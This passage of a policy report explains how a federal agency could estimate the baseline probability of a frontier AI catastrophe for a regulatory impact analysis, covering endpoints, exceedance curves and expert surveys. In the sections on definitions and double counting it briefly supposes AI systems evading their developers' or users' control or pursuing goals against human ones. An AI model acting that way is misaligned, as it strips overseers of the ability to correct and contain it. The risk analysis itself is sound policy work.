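# Estimating a baseline probability of frontier AI catastrophe for a federal regulatory impact analysis

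## The no-rule baseline in a federal regulatory analysis

A regulatory impact analysis is the study of costs, benefits and alternatives that a US federal agency prepares for a major rule. The agency forecasts the world with and without the rule, and counts the difference as the rule's effect. The forecast without the rule is the no-rule baseline. The baseline for a rule on truck emissions depends mostly on how many trucks will be on the road and how much they will pollute, and agencies have decades of data on both. If a rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not yet happened, the baseline has to include the probability of that catastrophe, and no agency keeps statistics that provide it.

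Rules on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, fall into this second group. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with AI, such as by using a model to plan the release of a pathogen. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against the intentions of those responsible for them. Before estimating the chance of a catastrophe from either, an agency must decide how much harm counts as one, because a lower threshold makes a catastrophe more likely and its average damage smaller.

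Suppose that Congress has authorized an agency to regulate frontier AI developers. The agency proposes a rule (the "frontier rule") that would require these companies to assess the catastrophic risks of their models and maintain safeguards against them. The agency's analysis covers 2028 to 2037. For each of those ten years, its economists would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe if the rule did not exist.

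### When the White House requires an analysis

The duty to prepare a regulatory impact analysis comes from Executive Order 12866, *Regulatory Planning and Review* (1993). For any "significant" regulatory action, an agency must send the White House the draft text, an explanation of the need for the rule, and an assessment of its potential costs and benefits. If the rule may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially harm such things as a sector of the economy, jobs or public health, the agency must also submit its underlying analysis. It must then quantify costs and benefits as far as feasible, both for the rule and for reasonable alternatives, including ones that involve no regulation.

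President Biden raised the dollar threshold to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump revoked that change on January 20, 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Presidential Executive Order 14094 (Joe Biden, 2023)*. The lower threshold was still in use in July 2026, as OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) shows. The 1993 order also left independent regulatory agencies out of the review, but Trump extended the review to them in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215. A frontier AI rule from the Federal Trade Commission would now go through much the same process as one from the Commerce Department.

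The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), runs that process. It normally has 90 days to clear the draft or return it to the agency with a written explanation. Disputes that OIRA cannot settle go to the president or vice president. The agency may not publish the rule until the review ends or its time runs out. Afterward, the agency must release its analysis and identify the changes it made at OIRA's suggestion, so outsiders can see whether a contested number changed during review.

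The analysis does not settle whether the rule goes ahead. *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025), by Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, describes the analysis as one input alongside legal limits, political viability and who gains and who loses. Still, under Clinton's order, agencies may adopt a rule only after a reasoned determination that its benefits justify its costs. For the frontier rule, that determination would depend heavily on the baseline probability.

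The order requires agencies to rely on the "best reasonably obtainable" information, which makes it hard to refuse an estimate merely because the data are poor. But it requires them to quantify benefits only as far as these "can be usefully estimated", and a skeptic could argue that the probability of an AI catastrophe cannot be. An agency that accepted this argument would still have to discuss the risk in words, because the order treats effects that are hard to measure as essential to consider.

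### What belongs in the baseline

OMB issued its instructions for the analysis in Circular A-4 on September 17, 2003. The circular defines the baseline as the best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed action and names four factors that an agency may need to consider.

The first factor is the evolution of the market, which for the frontier rule means how many companies will build frontier models by 2037, what those models will be able to do, and who will have access to them. The second is change in external factors that affect costs and benefits. Better defenses against epidemics or cyberattacks, for example, would lower the damage from misuse even if the models stayed the same. The third is change in other regulations, whether from the agency itself or from other governments. California, for example, enacted a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish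 safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and an analyst has to judge how much of that requirement will remain in force over the next decade. The fourth is the degree to which companies comply with other regulations, because a law that developers ignore does little to reduce the baseline risk.

The circular allows an agency to assume that the future without the rule will resemble the present. That assumption may be sensible for a mature industry, but it would be very hard to defend for frontier AI over ten years. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, notes that the circular also recommends considering how future technology may affect outcomes.

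An agency must measure a rule's costs and benefits against the same baseline. Many frontier developers already test their models and maintain safeguards voluntarily. If the agency assumes that they will continue without the rule, the rule's estimated cost is lower, because companies would pay for much of what it requires anyway, but its estimated reduction in risk is also smaller. If the agency assumes that they will stop, both estimates are higher. It may not combine the low cost from the first assumption with the high benefit from the second.

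Under the circular, agencies should consider measuring costs and benefits against more than one baseline when several are reasonable and the choice would significantly change the results. Its example is a 1998 Environmental Protection Agency rule on the disposal of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The agency had regulated PCB disposal since 1979 but had softened its policy in practice over the years, and those changes had cut the program's cost by more than $500 million a year. It therefore used one baseline based on the literal text of the 1979 rule and another based on what it was enforcing just before the revision. The frontier rule clearly meets the test for several baselines, because informed people's forecasts of what developers will do and how dangerous their models will become differ by far more than the two PCB baselines did.

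Agencies do not always follow these instructions. Researchers at the Mercatus Center graded the analyses behind 72 rules and gave four a zero on this question because the baseline was unclear or missing. Another 15 scored a one because the agency asserted a baseline without analysis or evidence. These 19 analyses make up about a quarter of the sample, and nothing suggests that those rules dealt with anything as hard to forecast as AI.

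### Which version of the circular applies

OMB replaced the 2003 circular in November 2023. In January 2025, Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directed OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one, which OMB did on February 12, 2025. The White House list of OMB memoranda shows no further change to Circular A-4 through June 24, 2026. The circular's content is still debated. Joseph Cordes, one of the eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, supports an update, with caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

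The reversal made little difference to the definition of a baseline. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared the 2003 text with the draft revision and found that the draft kept many of the same ideas, including the four factors. The versions differ more in how they value a forecast loss. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 version set a default discount rate of 2 percent and recommended a global point of view. The 2003 version uses higher rates and puts US residents first, and both choices affect the estimated damage from a catastrophe.

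### From a probability to a benefit

The basic calculation is short. The baseline expected loss in a year is the probability of the event in that year multiplied by the damage it would do:

expected loss = *p* × *D*

A rule can lower the probability, the damage or both, and its benefit for the year is the expected loss without the rule minus the expected loss with it. If the rule works only by making the event rarer, and removes a share *r* of the probability, this reduces to:

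benefit = *r* × *p* × *D*

In a hypothetical case, a catastrophe would cost US residents $500 billion, the frontier rule would prevent a fifth of such catastrophes, and compliance would cost $60 million a year. The agency's best estimate of the baseline probability is 1 in 1,000 per year, but it may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Baseline probability per year | Expected loss per year | Benefit of the rule per year | Benefit minus cost |
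|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $10 million | −$50 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | $100 million | $40 million |
| 1 in 100 | $5 billion | $1 billion | $940 million |

Because the formula only multiplies, a tenfold error in the probability becomes a tenfold error in the benefit, and no later step reduces it. In this case, the error also determines whether the rule appears to be worth its cost. An agency can use break-even analysis to calculate how much risk the rule would have to remove to justify its cost, but it still needs some idea of *p* to judge whether the answer is plausible.

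The probability also affects how much analysis the agency must do, so an agency that starts with a low guess may have less of a duty to check it. OIRA counts both benefits and costs toward the $100 million threshold. In the middle row the benefit alone reaches that threshold, while in the top row neither the benefit nor the cost does. OIRA could review the rule in either case, because the 1993 order also covers actions that raise novel legal or policy issues, but in the top row the fuller requirements to quantify and compare alternatives might not apply.

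### What to do when the probability is uncertain

Under Circular A-4, agencies should present a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for rules with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more, the level in the table's bottom row. If they can defend a full probability distribution for the uncertain quantity, they should report its average, spread, and high and low percentiles. The circular allows such distributions to come from expert judgment and mentions Delphi methods, in which specialists answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing those of others.

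If scientists disagree too much or know too little to support a defensible probability distribution, the agency should describe costs and benefits under separate plausible scenarios and give the evidence and assumptions behind each.

This choice has large consequences for the frontier rule. If the agency treats the three probabilities in the table as equally likely, the average benefit is $370 million a year, almost four times the middle estimate, and 90 percent of it comes from the bottom row. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how much weight the highest estimate deserves, which experts dispute. Separate scenarios keep that dispute visible, but the official who must decide then gets a range from a loss of $50 million a year to a gain of $940 million. An agency that picks the distribution has to show that its weights rest on evidence, which is difficult for an event with no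 track record.

### Whose losses count, and when

Under the 2003 circular, agencies should focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents, and report effects abroad separately. A pandemic that began with the misuse of an AI model would kill people in many countries, but the main estimate would include only the harm to US citizens and residents. This restriction depends on who is harmed, regardless of the source, so an attack on Americans with a foreign model belongs in the baseline even though a rule that binds only US developers might do nothing to prevent it. The agency therefore has to estimate how much of the total risk the rule can affect, and apply the rule's percentage reduction only to that portion.

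Future losses count for less than present ones. The circular calls for results at two discount rates: 7 percent, which approximates the average pre-tax return on private capital, and 3 percent, which approximates the rate at which society trades present consumption for future consumption. A benefit of $100 million at the end of each year from 2028 to 2037 is worth about $702 million at the start of the period at 7 percent and $853 million at 3 percent. It would be worth $898 million at the revoked version's 2 percent rate. Over ten years, the choice of rate matters far less than a tenfold disagreement about the probability. It matters more for harms that last for generations, for which the circular lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate.

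### No federal precedent for AI

No federal agency appears to have published a baseline probability of catastrophe for an AI rule. The Commerce Department has had two occasions to do so. One came in September 2024, when it proposed that companies report to it every quarter on their most computationally demanding AI models, including safety test results. The proposal was meant to gather information, so the department could estimate the hours of paperwork without estimating the risk of catastrophe.

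In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which set worldwide controls on exports of advanced chips and of the weights, or learned parameters, of the most capable closed models. The department justified the rule on grounds of national security, including the misuse of advanced AI, but did not estimate the yearly probability of the harms it described. The subject matter alone did not exempt the rule from Clinton's Executive Order 12866, because the order's exception for foreign-affairs rules does not cover exports of non-defense goods. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. An agency writing a frontier AI rule would therefore have no earlier federal estimate to adopt or correct.

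## Which harms count as a catastrophe

The probability of an AI catastrophe is undefined until an agency chooses an endpoint, the exact event whose probability a forecaster estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how much the choice matters. In one survey, the median AI expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if rapidly.

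### Definitions in use

Researchers have mostly asked about enormous events. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at 5 billion deaths and cites a 2022 survey that asked machine learning researchers about human extinction or humanity's "permanent and severe disempowerment". The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise that Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe, counted extinction as a world population below 5,000. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), used a lower threshold of harm in a Delphi study of 272 experts.

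Legislators have defined catastrophe to include much smaller events. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law as enacted, and the codified version at CounselStack, a legal database, has the same threshold. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its current definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), match California's almost word for word.

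| Harm that counts | Where it is used | Required link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | 2022 survey of machine learning researchers | AI causes it |
| World population below 5,000 | 2022 tournament | AI causes it |
| At least 5 billion deaths | Shulman and Thornley | None; nuclear war and pandemics also count |
| Death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years | 2022 tournament; Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes it, or it is "AI-related" |
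| More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilizational scale | Saeri and colleagues | It falls under one of 24 AI risks |
| More than 100,000 deaths in an epidemic | Expert forecasts of biological misuse | People cause it; forecasters estimate what AI adds |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Forecasting Research Institute | The event is "AI-driven" |
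| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A frontier model "materially contributes" through one of three listed behaviors |

The three behaviors are giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; and evading the developer's or user's control.

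The legal threshold is a political choice, and it has changed. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, sets it at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured.

Congress could decide which definition of catastrophe a federal agency uses. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced in July, uses the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds. It would also require enough risk mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. If the bill passed, regulators would need a probability of catastrophe under that definition even outside the regulatory impact analysis.

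### A hard case

Suppose that in 2031 a trained biologist releases a pathogen that kills 30,000 people, 2,000 of them in the United States. The epidemic costs the world economy $150 billion, including $15 billion in the United States. The biologist used a chatbot for part of the planning and published papers for the rest.

On size alone, this epidemic's 30,000 deaths are 600 times the 50-death threshold, but they fall short of 100,000 and far short of 10 percent of humanity, which would be more than 800 million people. A low threshold is useful because events near it may occur and give the agency some data. But it counts an accident with 60 deaths and a pandemic with 60 million as one catastrophe each, even though the pandemic is the main reason anyone wants the rule.

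Many of the definitions set one threshold for deaths and another for dollars, and count an event that meets either. Such an event is at least as likely as one that meets the easier threshold. Suppose an agency values each death at $10 million, a round number of the same order as the values federal agencies use. Fifty deaths then come to $500 million, fairly close to the $1 billion in the state laws. In the Forecasting Research Institute's question, the dollar threshold is 200 times as severe as the death threshold, so a forecaster's answer will depend mostly on how likely 50 deaths are. In the Delphi study, the death threshold is the more severe one, because a million deaths come to $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold. The biologist's epidemic causes far too few deaths to meet that study's death threshold, but it qualifies because it costs $150 billion.

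The state laws count only damage to or loss of property, which might exclude most of an epidemic's cost, such as wages lost while businesses are closed. SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also exclude falls in the value of equity, so a stock market crash after an AI incident would not count, however large.

Both laws require a single incident. If the biologist released the pathogen in two cities, an agency could reasonably treat the releases as one incident because they came from one plan. Fraud is harder to treat this way. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would total more than $100 billion, but no single theft would come close to that amount. Much of that crime may have nothing to do with AI, but the AI-enabled part could still become very large. Because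 these losses recur every year, an agency that adopts a single-incident endpoint can count them separately as a yearly cost, without estimating a probability of catastrophe for them.

Neither state's definition limits where the victims must be, so all 30,000 deaths from the epidemic count. Under the 2003 Circular A-4, however, the agency's main estimate would include only the US harm: $20 billion for 2,000 deaths plus $15 billion in economic losses. That total of $35 billion compares with $450 billion worldwide.

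### When AI is only part of the cause

The biologist's use of a chatbot would count if the endpoint covered any catastrophe in which AI played a part. The state laws are stricter and require the model to have given "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing the weapon, so help with booking travel would not qualify. The laws also exclude information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. A chatbot that summarized a published paper would probably fall outside the definition, while one that worked out why the biologist's experiment had failed might fall within it. Neither law defines "materially contribute", and the RAISE Act leaves large developers free to argue that another person or factor was responsible.

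The model must also be a frontier model, which both laws define as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The same help from a smaller model would count only under SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which apply to foundation models of any size.

Under these conditions, the two 50-person thresholds in the table describe quite different events. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute survey most often expected a major harm event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. If a model running a power grid made an accidental error that killed 60 people, the event would count in the survey. It would probably not count under SB 53, because the model neither attacked anything nor evaded control. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity, which would include many military uses. An agency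 that used the survey's probability for the statutory endpoint would include accidents that the statute leaves out.

The survey's participants also disagreed about how much catastrophic risk to attribute to AI. Those who attributed a large share to it argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others rejected that premise and considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks in their own right.

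For cost-benefit analysis, comparing the risk with and without frontier AI works better than testing whether someone used AI. Suppose the yearly chance of an epidemic like the biologist's would be 1.0 in 1,000 without frontier AI and is 1.5 in 1,000 with it. AI then adds a risk of 0.5 in 1,000. But by 2031 nearly everyone who plans such an attack may use a chatbot for something, so counting every epidemic in which AI was used would give a probability close to 1.5 in 1,000. As chatbots spread, that probability would rise toward the total risk of deliberate epidemics even if the models gave no useful help.

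The frontier rule could prevent more than the added risk, because a developer that monitors its users might catch a biologist who would have succeeded without the chatbot. The agency should therefore report both numbers and explain which one its estimate of the rule's effect applies to.

### The exceedance curve

An agency can use an exceedance curve instead of picking a single size of catastrophe. For each size of loss, the curve gives the yearly probability of a loss at least that large, so the probability never rises as the size increases. Insurers use such curves for hurricanes and earthquakes.

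A hypothetical exceedance curve for US losses from frontier AI, with deaths converted into dollars, starts at a 5 percent probability of losing at least $1 billion. The probability falls to 1 percent at $10 billion, 0.2 percent at $100 billion, and 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000, at $1 trillion. These numbers are invented, as are the typical losses below. Subtracting each probability from the one before it gives the probability of a loss between those two thresholds.

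| Loss in a year | Probability | Typical loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 4% | $3 billion | $120 million |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 0.8% | $30 billion | $240 million |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 0.15% | $300 billion | $450 million |
| More than $1 trillion | 0.05% | $3 trillion | $1,500 million |
| All losses above $1 billion | 5% | | $2,310 million |

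With finer and finer ranges, the total approaches the area under the curve:

expected loss = ∫₀^∞ P(*L* ≥ *x*) d*x*

Here *L* is the loss in a year. About two-thirds of the expected loss comes from the bottom range, although 99 out of 100 events cause smaller losses. An agency that estimated only the 5 percent probability, and assumed that a typical catastrophe costs $3 billion, would estimate the expected loss at $150 million a year and miss more than nine-tenths of the total.

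The curve also shows which losses a rule would prevent. Suppose the frontier rule stopped half of the events under $10 billion and none of the larger ones. It would prevent 40 percent of all catastrophes above the $1 billion threshold. The simple formula *r* × *p* × *D*, with the average loss for *D*, would give a benefit of 40 percent of the expected loss, or $924 million a year. The actual benefit would be $60 million a year, half of the $120 million expected annual loss from events under $10 billion. The formula is reliable only if a rule prevents large and small events in the same proportion.

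### Why different endpoints cannot be averaged

If one study puts the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss at 5 percent and another puts the chance of a $1 trillion loss at 0.05 percent, the estimates are compatible because they could be two points on the same curve of probability against loss size. Their average, about 2.5 percent, would be the probability of a loss of just under $3 billion on one such curve, which neither study estimated.

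Published estimates cannot be placed on one curve by size of harm alone, because they also differ in period, geography and the role of AI. Hadshar lists the tournament's forecasts for the death of 10 percent of humanity beside estimates for $1 trillion in damage and for a billion deaths, and notes the differences in footnotes. Shulman and Thornley treat the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe from AI as a minimum for the chance that AI kills at least 5 billion people. It is not strictly a minimum, because Ord is estimating the chance that humanity's long-term potential is destroyed, which could in principle happen with far fewer deaths.

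### Double counting

Agencies that estimate each type of risk separately and add the results may count some catastrophes more than once, because the categories can overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If a company had released the system too early to beat a rival, the same deaths could also appear under "competitive dynamics". The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. The estimates for those 18 risks alone add up to at least 180 percent, so the total cannot be a probability.

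Even categories that do not overlap cannot simply be added if more than one catastrophe could occur. Shulman and Thornley combine century-long risks of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. The sum is 18 percent, but assuming independence they multiply the chances of avoiding each one:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

The difference is small here but would be larger if the probabilities were higher. The agency would also need to count AI-assisted pandemics in either the AI figure or the pandemic figure, but not both.

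For the frontier rule, misuse and loss of control are the categories most likely to overlap. If a criminal uses an AI agent to attack a bank and the agent then spreads beyond the criminal's control, both apply. The agency could classify an event as misuse if a person set out to cause serious harm, and as loss of control otherwise. Which classification rule the agency uses matters less than applying it before anyone makes an estimate.

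### Harms without a common scale

Some feared outcomes are hard to place on a curve of deaths or dollar losses. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal whose definition of harm includes serious erosion of civil liberties and competition. The top severity level in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues includes "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". They concede that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million deaths at the same level. They also warn that small changes to these definitions could move individual risks above or below the 10 percent threshold.

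Some of this can be measured. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how many of the ten largest economies a published democracy index would class as authoritarian by 2040. The outcome can be checked, but it doesn't put a dollar value on the harm. Economists can infer the value of a small reduction in the risk of death from the wages people accept for risky work or what they pay for safety. No comparable market exists for keeping a democracy, and citizens disagree about when one has been lost. An agency would do better to describe these harms separately than to hide a guess about their value inside the main estimate.

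### Endpoints for the frontier rule

The agency could defend a curve of US losses with a few well-defined points. The lowest point could be a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in the US. This would stay close to state law and the pending House bill. Adopting the statutes' list of three behaviors as well would exclude ordinary accidents, but the endpoint would not match the statutes without it. Either way, accumulated fraud would need a separate estimate.

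A middle point could be a single event that costs the US at least $100 billion, counting deaths at the agency's usual value. At $10 million per death, 10,000 American deaths would reach that threshold. The biologist's epidemic would be below it but would still appear lower on the curve.

The agency could define the most extreme catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, because forecasters have already used that definition. It would then have to assume how many of the dead would be Americans. Shulman and Thornley assume that everyone faces the same risk, which is plausible when billions die but much less so for a regional disaster. This definition would exclude a future in which AI systems permanently took control from people but killed very few of them.

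## Surveys and Delphi panels of AI experts

Once an agency has chosen an endpoint, the simplest way to estimate its probability is to ask people who study AI. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about AI's long-run effects, including human extinction. In a Delphi study published in June 2026, Saeri and colleagues asked specialists in AI risk about harms up to 2030, which is much closer to the question an agency has to answer. The older surveys are useful mainly because AI Impacts tested how much the answers depend on the wording of the questions and on who takes part.

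### The AI Impacts surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports two rounds of a survey by AI Impacts. In 2022, AI Impacts invited researchers who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17 percent) took part. In October 2023, it invited around 20,000 researchers from five conferences and a journal, and 2,778 (15 percent) took part.

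AI Impacts randomly gave each 2023 respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists the results:

| Event | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
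| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people answer 5 percent and one answers 95 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 14 percent. An agency that based its expected loss on the mean would rely largely on the most pessimistic respondents.

None of the three versions specifies what respondents should assume about regulation. A researcher who expected governments to control the technology would presumably have given a lower number, so the answers already include the effect of whatever rules respondents had in mind, perhaps even one like the frontier rule. The questions also have either no deadline or one a century away, whereas the agency's analysis ends in 2037.

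The published answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and in October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that the results were coming soon. None appear to have come out since.

### How wording changes the answers

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high in both 2022 and 2023. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but random samples of the same researchers should not differ in this direction. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

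AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a mean of 9 percent. One would expect a number above 16.2 percent, since this question assumes the advanced technology exists and its worst category is at least as broad. Respondents may have given the worst outcome less because they also had to assign probability to good outcomes.

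Forecasts of AI progress were just as sensitive to how the question was framed. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to outperform people at all tasks, and the combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 2047. When the question was about all occupations, which should be nearly the same thing, the combined forecast did not reach 50 percent until 2116.

The largest known wording effect, a 750,000-fold difference, comes from a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study of college graduates. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning.

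AI Impacts doubts that its respondents meant such tiny numbers. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to write a whole percentage would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. These are good reasons to think that people who wrote 5 percent meant it, but they do not show that the same people would have given an equivalent answer in another format. For the frontier rule, even a tenfold difference could decide whether the benefits exceed the costs.

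### Who chooses to answer

AI Impacts received responses from 15 percent of the researchers it contacted, so the views of most are unknown. A commenter on Grace's (2024) *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* argued that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may never have opened the survey. In 2023, 38 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as the others, they would make up about 23 percent of everyone contacted, or 17 percent if they were three times as likely. Another commenter considered a threefold effect implausible because AI Impacts had presented the survey as being about AI progress.

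To reduce this bias, AI Impacts left risk out of its invitation and paid participants $50. Of those who started the 2023 survey, 95 percent reached the end. The best evidence against the bias is that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People with a cause to promote therefore cannot explain the overall median, though they could still have raised the mean. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to take part as the average researcher, although Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the answers.

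Other samples gave different numbers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent among people at a Harvard event on the subject, surveyed before it began. AI researchers had given a mean of 16.2 percent on a similar question. The Harvard survey came more than two years later and changed the wording slightly, but people who chose to attend such an event were probably more worried to begin with.

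### The 2026 Delphi study

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen or what the AI would be able to do. Saeri and colleagues asked more specific questions, defining each of the 24 risks for the experts and setting a deadline of September 2030.

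The 272 experts came from 37 countries. Each had at least two years of relevant work experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Experts estimated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of estimates per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Putting 15 points on the top level meant giving a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and again in November, the experts saw anonymous comments and the distribution of everyone's answers, and could revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

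The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments keep their existing practices but add no further measures aimed at AI risk. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risk. The table shows the mean probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Experts in this area | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
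|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | about 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | about 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | about 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | about 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The category closest to loss of control, AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, fell from about 17 percent to 9 percent.

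Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the experts' answers and recalculating the mean each time. An interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent shows how much the mean might vary between panels of similar experts. It does not mean that the true probability of catastrophe is 95 percent likely to lie in that range. If all the experts made the same mistake, the interval could be very narrow and still exclude the true probability. Saeri and colleagues write that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

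### How the severity scale affects the estimates

The scale covers ten kinds of harm, from deaths to loss of privacy, and experts could have different kinds in mind. Even within one kind, the definitions are loose. The catastrophic level for financial loss is described as ranging from "economic collapse" to global economic collapse, but it starts at $100 billion, about a third of 1 percent of annual US output. Experts who relied on the dollar figure would count many more events as catastrophic than experts who relied on the description.

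The researchers originally set this threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after trying the survey on six experts, partly because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. But they left the upper limit of the severe level at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to round it up to catastrophic or down to severe.

The format may also have influenced the answers. An expert with no idea how severe the harm would be might spread the points evenly over the five levels, which would put 20 percent on catastrophe, and the means for the two highest risks are very close to that. But the AI Impacts respondents also divided 100 percent among five outcomes and gave the worst one only 9 percent on average, so the format does not force such a high answer.

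The low estimates also show signs of a problem. Even with pragmatic mitigations, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. One of those risks is that AI exposes users to toxic content. For harm of that kind, the scale defines a catastrophe as societal breakdown, such as civil war. It is hard to believe that specialists see a 1 in 20 chance of this within five years, even with sensible precautions. Some may have been reluctant to put 0 or 1 point on any level.

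### Is business as usual the no-rule baseline?

Taken at face value, the Delphi figures would make the frontier rule easy to justify. If every catastrophe on the scale cost US residents at least $100 billion, a 21 percent chance would mean an expected loss of at least $21 billion over five years. A rule that cost $60 million a year would break even by preventing less than 2 percent of that loss.

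The business-as-usual scenario resembles a no-rule baseline, and few other published estimates specify what safety measures to assume. But the baseline also has to include likely changes, such as the RAISE Act taking effect or developers adding safeguards as their models improve. An expert who took the scenario literally would have left out any new measures after September 2025, making their probability too high for a baseline. Another expert might have counted the regular addition of safeguards as existing practice, and the published averages combine both readings.

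The estimates also cover harm anywhere in the world from any kind of AI, and they end in 2030, less than three years into the agency's ten-year analysis. Because the categories overlap, the estimates cannot simply be added together.

The mitigation scenario is vaguer still. Saeri and colleagues kept its description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One might have pictured voluntary testing and another an international treaty, so the agency cannot treat the fall from 21 percent to 12 percent as the effect of its own rule.

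### Who was on the Delphi panel
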